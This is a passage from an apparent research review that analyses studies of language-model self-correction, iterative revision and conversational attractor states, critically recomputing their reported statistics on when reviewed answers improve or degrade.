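Paraphrasing is some distance from reflection, because nobody has asked the model to improve anything. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, came closer. They took the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference and had GPT-5.5 revise each one ten times for clarity and concision, while preserving every claim and number. At a temperature of 0, the first revision changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the average edit closely followed the curve

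Δₜ ≈ 0.0585e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

where t is the number of revisions already made. The first term shrinks by 60% each round. The curve therefore gives edits of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds, and then levels off at 0.7%.

Many texts stopped changing altogether, at least for a round:

| | Temperature 0 | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that came back unchanged at least once | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
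| Average number of rounds before this first happened | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Abstracts unchanged in the tenth round | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The last row complicates the first because abstracts that came back unchanged once did not always stay that way. At a temperature of 0, four of them changed again in the tenth round. GPT-5.5 must therefore have retained some randomness, since a fully deterministic model would have kept returning the same text. At the default temperature, 19 of the 47 abstracts that had once come back unchanged were different again after the last round. Their unchanged rounds were only pauses, as one would expect from a random system that makes very small edits.

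The prompt also encouraged GPT-5.5 to stop by telling it to keep a sentence unchanged if it was already optimal and to avoid needless paraphrasing. The paraphrase loops used nearly the opposite instruction, which is probably much of the reason they ended in cycles while the abstracts stopped changing.

Wu and colleagues did not disturb the settled abstracts, so these fixed points may not be attractors. Different drafts of the same abstract might well settle at different versions, since the first revision changed only about 6% of the text and later ones changed less. Abstracts from the same conference in 2020 gave similar results to the newer ones. The first revision changed 7.6% of the text, and the abstracts reached a fixed point after an average of 3.0 rounds.

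The prose did get better as the abstracts settled, at least by another model's ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts, and rated the tenth best every time. It gave the final versions 5 out of 5 for clarity, concision and style, compared with 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the originals. It found no loss of technical meaning. The concision score rose by only 0.3 points after the first revision, which made the largest edits, but by another 0.8 over the next nine, which made small ones. Perhaps small cuts matter a lot to concision, or perhaps the judge was biased toward whichever version looked most finished.

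### Self-critique that may not add anything

Of these studies, *The Mirror Loop* most directly presents settling as a failure of reflection. It covers 144 sequences from GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflective writing. In each sequence, the model tried ten times to improve its previous answer. Half the sequences included one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a fact.

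Without the check, the average edit size fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. In the sequences with a check, the average rose 28%, from 0.148 just before the check to 0.190 just after. The paper calls the settled state "epistemic stasis", meaning the model has stopped learning anything.

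The instructions weaken that conclusion a good deal. In every round except the one with the check, the model had to improve or correct its answer without adding new information. A model that obeyed would produce roughly the pattern in the data, regardless of what it could find by itself. The settling was also incomplete. By the paper's main criterion, a three-round average edit below 0.05, only 9 of the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini sequences levelled off, and Gemini was still changing 17% of its text in rounds six and seven.

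Edit size is a poor measure of learning. The late average of 0.087 happens to be the distance between the two sentences about the drug. The rise after the outside check is just as hard to interpret, because a false or irrelevant statement might have caused as much rewriting. *The Mirror Loop* reports that accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly, but it gives no figures.

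### Settling at a better answer

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a model to make its answers less biased or less toxic, without telling it what was wrong with a particular answer, and scored the quality of its output in every round. Most of the work used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and kept the whole conversation in its context. On multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, performance peaked in the first round and stayed there. When the model wrote freely, toxicity fell over several rounds and levelled off by about the sixth.

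So a model can settle on a better answer than it started with when the only outside input is a repeated request. This result may not apply to reasoning, which Liu and colleagues left out because the evidence on it is disputed. An instruction to avoid toxic language specifies what kind of fault to look for, but an instruction to check a proof doesn't identify which step might be wrong.

Liu and colleagues also sampled several answers in each round and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation shrank over the rounds and kept shrinking after performance levelled off. Unlike the paraphrasing models, Zephyr could see everything it had written before, so its growing certainty could reflect a deepening attractor basin. But its confidence also became a better guide to whether it was right, which suggests that at least some of the extra certainty was justified.

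Another experiment provides evidence against deepening. Liu and colleagues replaced the moral instruction with an immoral one in rounds 2, 5 and 8, and tracked the model's internal activations along a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The activations shifted towards toxicity immediately each time. A single contrary instruction therefore reversed the earlier convergence, even in round 8, although Liu and colleagues describe that convergence as irreversible. The model seems to have settled into a response to an instruction it kept receiving. Because the experiment varied only the instruction, it can't show how firmly a model holds a particular answer when the instructions stay the same.

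### One push, and a comparison with no push

Of these studies, only Kaplanski's let a loop run, disturbed it once, and checked where it ended up. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps, with each continuation added to the end. At a fixed step, Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens, taken from late in a different run so that it read like a plausible continuation. Kaplanski represented the loop's state by embedding the last 4,000 characters of the text and assigning the embedding to one of 12 clusters.

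Each run with inserted text had two control runs with the same starting text and settings but no insertion. When the insertion was about 40 tokens long, roughly half the runs ended in a different cluster from their control. With longer insertions, the rate levelled off at about 67%. The two controls ended in different clusters from each other 35% of the time, so the effect of the longer insertions was only about 32 percentage points. Off-topic insertions had no visible effect, with switching rates of 22% to 26%.

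Kaplanski also counted the runs that jumped to a new cluster when the passage was inserted and were still outside their original cluster at the end, because ending in a different cluster from its twin doesn't prove that the passage moved a run permanently. This measure is close to the reverse of basin stability, the probability that a system returns after a random push.

The result depended heavily on how much history the loop kept. When it kept only the last 12,000 characters, 36% of runs escaped in this sense after a 400-token insertion. When it kept everything, the figure passed 50% at about the same insertion length and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500 tokens. With the shorter memory, the inserted passage dropped out of the input after 10 to 15 steps, and the loop could then drift back. With the full history, the passage stayed in the input until the end, so that figure measures escape under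 a continuing disturbance rather than after a temporary one.

A long transcript might entrench a model's first answer if it is full of "yes, this is correct", but it also preserves any objection that someone has put into it. A loop with a short memory can lose both distractions and corrections. Kaplanski also notes that such loops are harder to redirect with a single insertion, but harder to put back on course after they drift.

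At the largest doses, 74% to 79% of runs escaped when the insertion consisted of several different passages, compared with 54% to 58% when it was one passage repeated. This may be because the model can more easily distinguish a repeated passage from the text around it and continue as before.

These numbers also depend on the measuring method. A stricter definition of escape required a run to end in the same new cluster it first jumped to. After 400 inserted tokens with the shorter memory, 16% of runs met this definition, or 27% when Kaplanski embedded only the model's latest reply instead of the last 4,000 characters. With the full history, the stricter rate was 51% at 1,500 tokens but only 32% at 2,000, as if a longer insertion were less effective. Kaplanski traced about half of this dip to timing, because the first measurement came when the text consisted mostly of the inserted passage,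 so the "new cluster" was largely the insertion's own. Running the loops for another 50 steps removed most of the dip. A researcher who stopped at step 30 and used only one definition could easily have mistaken the dip for a real feature of the landscape.

### Conversations between copies of a model

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's reply becomes the other's input, which makes a loop with no fixed text to preserve. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing and behaviour, Anthropic described 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, each 30 turns long. The conversations usually moved from greetings to the nature of consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual language, and sometimes ended in emoji and near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average, and one transcript contained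 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had been given a specific task or role. Very different starting points could therefore lead to the same state, which suggests that the basin is broad. There is less reason to think it is deep. Most of the tests never reached the state, and when the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage. We also can't tell from these figures whether a conversation would have returned to the same themes if someone had changed the subject.

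Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for similar patterns in more ordinary conversations. Two copies of a model debated 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, usually for 20 turns, with one copy in favour and the other against. Ko and Geiping embedded each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result mainly reflected how the model argued. Conversations from different models began in the same region and moved apart over successive turns. When Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with new random seeds, the conversations ended in regions similar to those of the original runs. Conversations also separated by model when neither copy had a side to defend.

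The paper's main statistic is less convincing, because it can't fall below 1 and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separate regions. For each model, the statistic divides the average squared distance between that model's end points and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own end points. The average squared distance between two sets of points always equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of both sets, so two identical sets would score 2. The eight models score from 1.50 to 4.08.

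The figures in the appendix support the weaker claim that the models end up in different places on average. They imply that the centres for GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, the closest pair, are about 0.08 apart in squared distance, while chance alone would produce about 0.01 with 20 topics per model. But the spreads around those centres are 0.14 and 0.07, so the regions are broad compared with the gap between them.

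An attractor should also draw nearby states together. For three of the eight models, the end points for different topics were closer together than the starting points, but for the other five they were further apart. Drift in a direction specific to each model describes those five at least as well as an attractor does. When neither copy had a side to defend, the opinions each model reported levelled off at a strength typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

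Ko and Geiping also paired different models, so that each continuously disturbed the other. Across 17 pairs, the two models ended an average of 24% closer together than they did when each talked to itself. How much a conversation changed course depended on which models were paired. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end points, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku tends to do.

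### Stable wording and lasting errors

A text can pick up errors before it stabilizes. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that distortion builds up as models repeatedly translate a text. How much builds up depends on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and careful prompting reduces it. Translation back and forth was also one of the most repetitive tasks Wang and colleagues tried, scoring 0.87. Once the wording starts to repeat, any distortion in it repeats too, and a graph of edit distance would show that the text had stabilized but not that it was distorted.

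This makes it reasonable to worry that errors will persist, because a review that barely changes the text will usually leave its errors in place. But most of these loops didn't test that, since the abstracts contained no known mistakes and the debates had no correct side. Where Liu and colleagues did score the output, the settled state was better than the starting one. The arithmetic and code tasks in *The Mirror Loop* came closest to a direct test because each answer was either right or wrong. Counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong would have been a better measure of entrenchment than the size of the edits.

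## Before-and-after tests: whether reviewed answers improve

The most direct test of reflection is to mark a model's answers right or wrong before and after it reviews them. Researchers have run many such tests since 2023, and the changes in accuracy range from gains of more than 20 percentage points to losses of nearly 40. The results vary mostly because the tests differed in how they used the correct answers, what the review prompt asked for, how many first answers were right, and how easy the answers were to check.

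### Early gains that relied on the right answers

In 2023, several new methods made self-correction look very promising. Researchers hoped that models would find it easier to recognise an error than to avoid it. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own output and then rewrites it. In Reflexion, a model writes a reflection on a failed attempt and keeps it in context for the next one. A third method, RCI, raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

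But the Reflexion and RCI experiments were among those that used the known answers to protect right responses from revision. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of review with and without this protection, for up to two rounds:

| | First answers | After review, right answers protected | After review of every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
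| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The protection turned every loss into a gain. GPT-4's first-round drop on GSM8K, from 191 right answers to 183, became the best-known evidence against self-correction. By Reitich's bounds, GPT-4 changed 4% to 9% of its right answers to wrong ones, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers is unknown. The drop is therefore evidence that GPT-4 corrupted right answers, but not that it repeated its errors.

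The protected runs are more useful for judging persistence, because only wrong answers went through review. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model would fix half its errors in two rounds if it replaced each wrong answer with a random option it hadn't yet tried. GPT-3.5 fixed 57%, so this kind of elimination could explain most of its 14-point gain. GPT-4 fixed only 7 of its 36 errors, when elimination would have fixed about 18. It must have kept many of its wrong answers or switched to other wrong options that it rated just as likely. The totals don't distinguish between these two cases, but either would be better evidence of persistence than the well-known fall from 191 to 183.

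Self-Refine had a different problem. In one of its tests, the apparent self-correction came from better instructions. The test asked a model to write text that included given concepts, and the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original instruction had. When Huang and colleagues reran the test with the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 after review. When they put the full requirements in the first instruction, the score fell from 81.8 to 75.1 after review.

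In a 2024 critical survey of these studies, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues call a test unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the right answers, and unfair if it starts from worse answers than the model could have given. They found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks using only its own feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, or after training on large amounts of correction data. They identified producing the feedback as the main difficulty, which suggests that models can often fix an error once something has identified it.

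### What the review prompt asks for

Small changes in a review prompt can have large effects. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-2 that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked it to report any serious problems, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% in one round. When they asked it to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why, its accuracy fell only to 58%.

A temperature of zero and a neutral prompt aren't enough to make self-correction work, although *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that they are. Huang and colleagues ran Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo at a temperature of zero and told them the answer could be "either correct or incorrect", which is about as neutral as a review prompt can be. Both models lost accuracy.

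Another of their prompts asked GPT-4-Turbo to find the problems with its answer if it was wrong. On 200 CommonSenseQA questions, the number of right answers fell from 168 to 149 after one review, then rose to 162 after a second. At least 13 of the 51 answers that were wrong after the first review must have become right in the second, so the first review did not trap the model in those errors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied a prompt that leans towards doubt: "Are you sure? Think and answer again." They used it on 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ, and all nine models they tested lost accuracy. They report the share of right answers that each model overturned, and one can work out the share of errors it corrected from the change in accuracy:

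| Model | First answers right | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 11% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 84% | 13% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 8% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 29% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 34% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 27% | 20% |

On a yes/no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the last two columns show how often each model changed its answer when it was right and when it was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B switched most of the time in both cases, which is nearly the opposite of entrenchment. GPT-4o, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 were almost three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, so their reviews gave some information about which answers were wrong. They still lost accuracy because they started with four to five times as many right answers as wrong ones.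 In these three models, 63% to 77% of errors persisted, but an even larger share of right answers did too.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the request for ten rounds. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times, which means it changed at least 57% of its answers per round on average. The one-round figures imply that it changed only 39% in the first round. A mixture of stable and unstable questions can't explain the rise, because both figures are averages over all the questions. If the two tests are comparable, the model became more likely to change its answers as the conversation went on, which is the opposite of a deepening attractor basin. Many of its answers came close to alternating between yes and no.

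The wording of the question probably explains much of this. In Llama-3-8B, Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly each layer favoured the right answer over the wrong one, and the pattern after "Are you sure?" closely resembled the pattern after "You are wrong." They also removed each part of the input in turn to measure how much the probability of the final answer changed. When a model overturned a right answer, removing the request to reconsider most often had the largest effect. Repeating the original question after that request reduced these failures.

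The same study found larger losses on tasks with several steps. In a text-based game where a model has to complete household tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 35% to 14%, and it failed on 77% of the tasks it had first completed. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 92% of the tasks it had first completed, but there were only 13 such tasks. In its failed second attempts, o1-mini wrote an average of 15 "think" steps, compared with 5 in normal runs, and some attempts got stuck writing these steps instead of acting. Because the model had succeeded on its first attempt, this doesn't show that it was attached to its first answer.

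### A prompt that prevents losses

In more recent models, the average effect of review is smaller. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested seven models on GSM8K, a harder set of maths problems called MATH, and StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several steps of reasoning. In each round, the model received the question, its previous answer and a request to refine it, according to an earlier version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026). OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini showed no net change. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Claude's gain amounts to only three answers in 500, so it is best read as no clear change.

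Liu and Meng found that a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not. The break-even rate depends on the starting accuracy and the correction rate, so this figure is not a general threshold. A model that starts at 95% and fixes a tenth of its errors breaks even at a corruption rate of 0.53%, so strong models on easy problems should have a boundary near 0.5%. A model that starts at 50% with the same correction rate could spoil up to 10% of its right answers before losing accuracy.

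GPT-4o-mini had a corruption rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most 2 points per round, so the loss must have built up over at least four rounds if the rate stayed about the same. Liu and Meng then used a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. The corruption rate fell to zero, and the model gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that already corrupted very few answers.

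This is good evidence that the wording had caused the loss, but the new prompt protected right answers by making the model leave nearly all its answers alone, including its errors. If no right answers turned wrong, the gain of 0.2 points means the model corrected only about one answer in 500. In terms of the two-state theory, the prompt moved both rates towards zero, where every answer stays as it began. Someone who tested only one prompt could therefore conclude that GPT-4o-mini was entrenched, if they used this one, or too willing to change, if they used the original.

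Liu and Meng similarly conclude that a prompt can prevent damage but that gains require a higher correction rate, probably through training. They also tried stopping revisions based on the model's confidence. This prevented further losses, but asking the model for its confidence lowered the score by 3.8 points.

### Answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found gains in most of their tests, partly because they chose tasks where a second look seemed likely to help. One was satisfiability (SAT), in which a model must assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice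 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

They tested five models at a temperature of zero and published all four outcomes, from right to right through wrong to wrong. These give the correction and corruption rates directly. In each cell below, the first number is the share of errors the model fixed and the second is the share of right answers it spoiled:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | HLE |
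|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 15% / 24% | 10% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 1% | 24% / 25% | 19% / 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 14% / 24% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 1% | 22% / 7% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 9% / 0.5% | 16% / 27% |

The SAT results are the clearest case of intrinsic self-correction in these studies. Without outside help, the models fixed at least half their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65% correct, and Gemini Pro from 97% to 100%, though it had few errors to fix. Whatever held the models to their first answers on other tasks had little effect when they could work out for themselves that an answer failed.

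On HLE, all five models became more accurate, though only DeepSeek V3.1's and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant. These gains can be misleading, because four of the five models also changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues report these spoiled answers as a share of all questions, which makes the problem look much smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, spoiled 8.5 answers per hundred questions, but it had only 11 right answers per hundred to begin with.

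The gains on HLE may not reflect much correction either. HLE uses questions selected because leading models had failed them, so a model's first choice can do worse than a guess. With five options, guessing would be right 20% of the time, and four of the five models started below that. Replacing those four models' answers with almost anything else would tend to raise their scores. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a right first answer stayed right after review 23% of the time, and a wrong one became right 12% of the time, so the first answer's correctness predicts very little about the second's. This looks more like answering again than correcting an identified mistake, and it suggests little entrenchment.

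On the individual BBEH tasks, review helped more when the answer was easier to check. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how checkable each task was, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain. The gain also correlated with how much reasoning the task required, at 0.54. On tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, review helped little or made the answers worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse after review in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Codenames has no definite right clue to check against, and the review prompt seems to have worked as an instruction to write a different one.

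Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a fresh attempt that used the same amount of computation, so the SAT gains could come partly from the extra computation. However, the very low corruption rates would be hard to explain if the models were just starting again.

### Gains that depend on the starting point

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results of any large comparison. It uses a benchmark called CorrectBench to test eleven self-correction methods on questions about everyday knowledge, science, maths and programming. On average across the models, Self-Refine added 6.7 points on MATH and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions that check its first response, added 4.2 points on MATH and 18.9 on GPQA.

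The large gains on GPQA started from an accuracy of 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would give 25%. If the models saw those options, the basic prompt must have been badly flawed, and almost any second request could have helped. The final scores of 37% and 41% are better than guessing, so the reviews probably added something, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from correcting errors and how much from making up for a poor starting prompt.

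The choice of starting prompt also matters on GSM8K. Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.2%, but a starting prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reached 92.0% on its own. On MATH, step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy to 72.6%, while Chain-of-Verification raised it to 79.3%, so a weak starting prompt doesn't explain all the gains. Models with strong first answers, such as DeepSeek-V3, gained very little.

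Tie and colleagues also measured the correction and corruption rates of Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, which they describe as effective correction with few mistakes. Combining the rates for each dataset with Claude's starting accuracy gives a less impressive picture:

| Dataset | Claude's first answers right | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Expected change |
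|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32% | 32% | 8% | +19 points |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81% | 36% | 8% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88% | 52% | 7% | +0.2 points |

Claude was best at fixing errors on HotpotQA, but the expected gain there is almost nothing because most of its first answers were already right. The calculation assumes that the measured rates apply to Claude's own answers, but Tie and colleagues took the test answers from several models. Claude was therefore partly correcting other models' errors, which may be easier than correcting its own.

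When Tie and colleagues removed the outside tools that Reflexion works with, accuracy on GSM8K in CorrectBench fell from 86.5% to 67.6%. For accuracy to fall that far, the models must have changed at least 22% of their right answers to wrong ones. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models were getting "stuck" and kept producing wrong answers, but keeping wrong answers would not lower the score. The models may have become stuck on the new errors afterwards, which would support entrenchment, but showing this would require a record of the answers round by round.

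### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors than two weaker ones, which suggests that entrenchment may not fade as models improve. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek's chat model was right 94% of the time and corrected 16.7% of its errors in one review. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and corrected 29.1%. The paper calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox" and proposes that it arises because stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors.

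The one-review comparison is too small to establish a paradox. DeepSeek made 30 errors and corrected five, while GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168. With three more corrections, DeepSeek would have roughly matched GPT-3.5's rate. If its true correction rate were the same as GPT-3.5's, it would fix five or fewer of 30 errors about 15% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference in rates runs from about 8 points in DeepSeek's favour to 22 points in GPT-3.5's.

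Another result from the same experiment casts further doubt on the gap. When each model first tried to locate its error and then used its guess as a hint, DeepSeek corrected eight errors, or 26.7%, matching GPT-3.5's rate without a hint. The paper states that hints hurt all the models, but its figures show that they hurt only GPT-3.5 and Claude.

After up to three rounds, the gap was much larger. DeepSeek had corrected 6 of 30 errors (20%) and GPT-3.5 had corrected 114 of 168 (68%), a difference too large to plausibly be chance. A constant rate of 26.8% per round would have corrected 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, which is close to the actual result, so there is no sign that its errors became harder to fix. DeepSeek's 20% fits a constant rate of 7% per round, but it also fits a mixture in which a few errors are easy to fix and the rest are almost impossible. With only 30 errors, it is hard to tell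 which is right.

DeepSeek's errors were probably harder to fix, but that doesn't mean they sat in deeper attractor basins. DeepSeek got 94% of the problems right, so its errors came from the hardest 6%. GPT-3.5 missed a third of the problems, including many that were easy enough to solve on a second try. This difference alone would give DeepSeek a lower correction rate, even if both models had the same chance of correcting any particular problem.

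Error depth adds to an explanation based on question difficulty only if it predicts a difference between models on the same question. One test is to compare DeepSeek's and GPT-3.5's correction rates on the problems both got wrong. If the rates are equal, DeepSeek's lower overall rate can be explained by its remaining questions being harder. If DeepSeek still corrects fewer, its errors have some property that makes them harder to correct. The paper doesn't make this comparison. It does classify the errors, but each model labelled its own, and the DeepSeek percentages of 44%, 33% and 22% can't describe all 30 errors because 22% of 30 is 6.6. They fit four, three and two errors out of nine.

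Other studies also favour the simpler explanation. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repair their own programs, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. Stav and colleagues' results don't show a general paradox either. On SAT, the correction rate mostly rose with first-answer accuracy, from 50% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini Pro. On the open BBEH tasks, Gemini Pro had by far the best first answers but the lowest correction rate. On HLE, its correction rate was in the middle. A stronger model makes its errors on harder questions, but it is also better at finding and repairing errors, and either effect can be larger.

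How hard an error is to fix also depends on the method of checking. *BiVerify* compared three verification methods on the same 1,190 first answers, 647 of them wrong. Two methods that use programs to check the solution fixed 9.4% and 12.2% of the errors, while BiVerify fixed 40.3%. Each method also changed about 4% of the right answers to wrong ones. Each program-based method therefore missed some errors that BiVerify fixed, amounting to at least a quarter of the 647. If depth means resistance to correction, an error's depth depends on how the answer is reviewed.

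### When the same kind of mistake returns

A model can replace a wrong answer with another that makes the same mistake, and most before-and-after tests can't detect this. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) recorded the kind of mistake as well as whether the answer was valid. They asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

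The models had to produce four puzzles at a time without copying existing ones. In half the sessions they invented the puzzles, and in the other half they looked for suitable trick questions that weren't already in the test. Three language models judged the puzzles. For each rejected puzzle, the model that had submitted it explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

Only 23% of the first puzzles were valid, and this rose to 44% after reflection. Only puzzles the judges had rejected went back for revision, so the score could not fall, and the models had the judges' verdicts to work from. This makes the gain closer to Huang and colleagues' protected runs than to intrinsic self-correction. The gain also looks much like what a second try alone would produce, since reflection fixed about 27% of the failed puzzles, not much more than the 23% of first attempts that were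 valid.

When a second attempt failed, 85% of the time it failed in the same way as the first. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads spreading across a lake, and its reasoning included the false claim that the riddle was not part of the test. Its second attempt repeated both the justification and the riddle.

The 85% figure partly reflects how common a few kinds of failure were. If the second failures had been drawn at random from the overall mix, 75% would still have matched the first. The extra 10.7 points are statistically solid, but the comparison pooled all eight models. If each model tends to make a different mistake, its failures will match more often than the pooled mix predicts, even if the second attempt is unaffected by the first.

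Weatherhead and colleagues warn that without strong outside signals, "reflection will entrench failure modes by rehearsing them", but their own control gives this little support. In the control, the models made a second attempt in which they only had to replace the failed puzzles, without using the advice they had written. These attempts repeated the original kind of failure 88.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% to 84.7% for attempts that used the advice. The difference is too small to show that reflection helped, but it gives no sign that rehearsing a mistake made it more likely to return. The models probably repeated their mistakes because they tended to make them on this task, with or without reflection.

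## Experiments with planted errors and measured prior beliefs

Before-and-after tests can't easily separate stubborn errors from hard questions. Experimenters can address this by planting the error. They keep the question and the mistake fixed, vary the model's starting point, and check whether its final answer changes, which is the central prediction of the attractor account. On questions with no known answer, they can measure what the model seems to believe at first and check whether that predicts how its belief changes.

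### The same error from the user and from the model

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the 3 to 2 when it appeared in the user's message, but when it appeared in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply without correcting the error.

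The benchmark has three levels of difficulty. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with plainly wrong answers. The next has 1,313 GSM8K problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into each worked solution. The hardest has 448 maths problems with flawed solutions that a language model actually produced.

Tsui measures accuracy as the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error, and defines the blind spot as

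blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3%. Both figures are easy to misread, because the blind spot is a ratio and not the share of errors that a model misses. Three models on the hardest level show the difference:

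| Model | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in own reply | Blind spot | Accuracy, own reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 39% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% | 19.4% |

Llama's blind spot is more than twice as large as DeepSeek's, but moving the error to the user's message produced only 16 more correct answers per hundred for Llama, compared with 30 for DeepSeek. Adding "Wait" removed Llama's blind spot completely, but Llama still got four out of five problems wrong.

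The two versions also differ in whether the model has to keep writing. It must reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it can stop at once if the planted text already looks finished. Adding "Wait" removes that option. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from models that stop writing rather than models that examine the error and accept it. When Tsui raised the length limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 93.8% with the error in the user's message, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% with the error in its own reply. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it sits in the conversation.

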